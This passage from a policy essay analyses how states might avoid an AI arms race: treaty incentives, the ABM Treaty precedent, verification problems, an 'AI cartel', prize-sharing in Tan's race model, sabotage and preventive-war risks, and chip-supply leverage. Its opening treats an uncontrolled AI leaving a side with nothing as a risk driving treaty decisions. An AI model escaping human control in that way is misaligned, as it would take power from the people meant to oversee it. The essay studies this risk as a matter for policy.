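A treaty that kept the two sides level would leave A with 300 fewer units than winning the race peacefully. If the only danger were a war that ruined both sides, A would sign only if it thought refusing carried at least an 87% chance of war. If the danger were an uncontrolled AI that left A with nothing, A would sign at a 35% chance. Fear of losing control of AI may therefore be a better basis for a treaty than fear of a rival's threats, if the leader believes the danger is real and that the treaty would reduce it.

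The United States and the Soviet Union protected each other's deterrents through the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited missile defenses that could have weakened retaliation. The United States withdrew in 2002, when it was far stronger than Russia and wanted defenses against smaller states. A treaty on AI would be under similar pressure if one side pulled ahead.

It would also be harder to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognizable. Companies might join to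 avoid losing access to valuable markets.

Good monitoring might not be enough to stop a race. In Tan's model, it calms the players while both are far from AGI, because each can see that the other poses no immediate threat. But once one side sees that the other is close, it may rush to deploy an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. In the example where the loss from ruin is set at 1,000, the loser would have to receive about 49.5% of the prize to remove the suicide region. A smaller share would still help, but the leader would have to give up almost all of its advantage to end the pressure to race.

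### Whose share would survive?

The strategy-stealing argument was about 99 human groups, but under MAIM only those that can sabotage a major AI project have a direct role. The United States and China clearly have the resources to try. Delaney thinks Russia may have even more reason than China to attack American AI, since it can't otherwise compete. But stopping a rival's project would not give Russia an AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

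Even a stable balance between the United States and China could leave everyone else far behind. If the two countries start with 80% of the world's resources and grow 10% a year while everyone else grows 2%, as in the earlier example, the rest of the world's share falls from 20% to about 5% in 20 years. An AI cartel might have the same effect if its members shared the best technology only with each other.

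A sovereignty guarantee that protected nuclear deterrents would cover nuclear states and the allies they have promised to defend. To protect other countries, the leaders would also have to give up powerful non-nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might train military drones to refuse offensive missions and prove they had done so, but they consider this one of their most speculative ideas.

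An agreement to divide the benefits of AI could protect smaller countries' shares more directly, but most of these countries have little to bargain with. Taiwan and the Netherlands are among the few exceptions. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so both could slow AI development in the United States and China without attacking anyone. They would lose this leverage if those two countries learned to make the chips and machines themselves.
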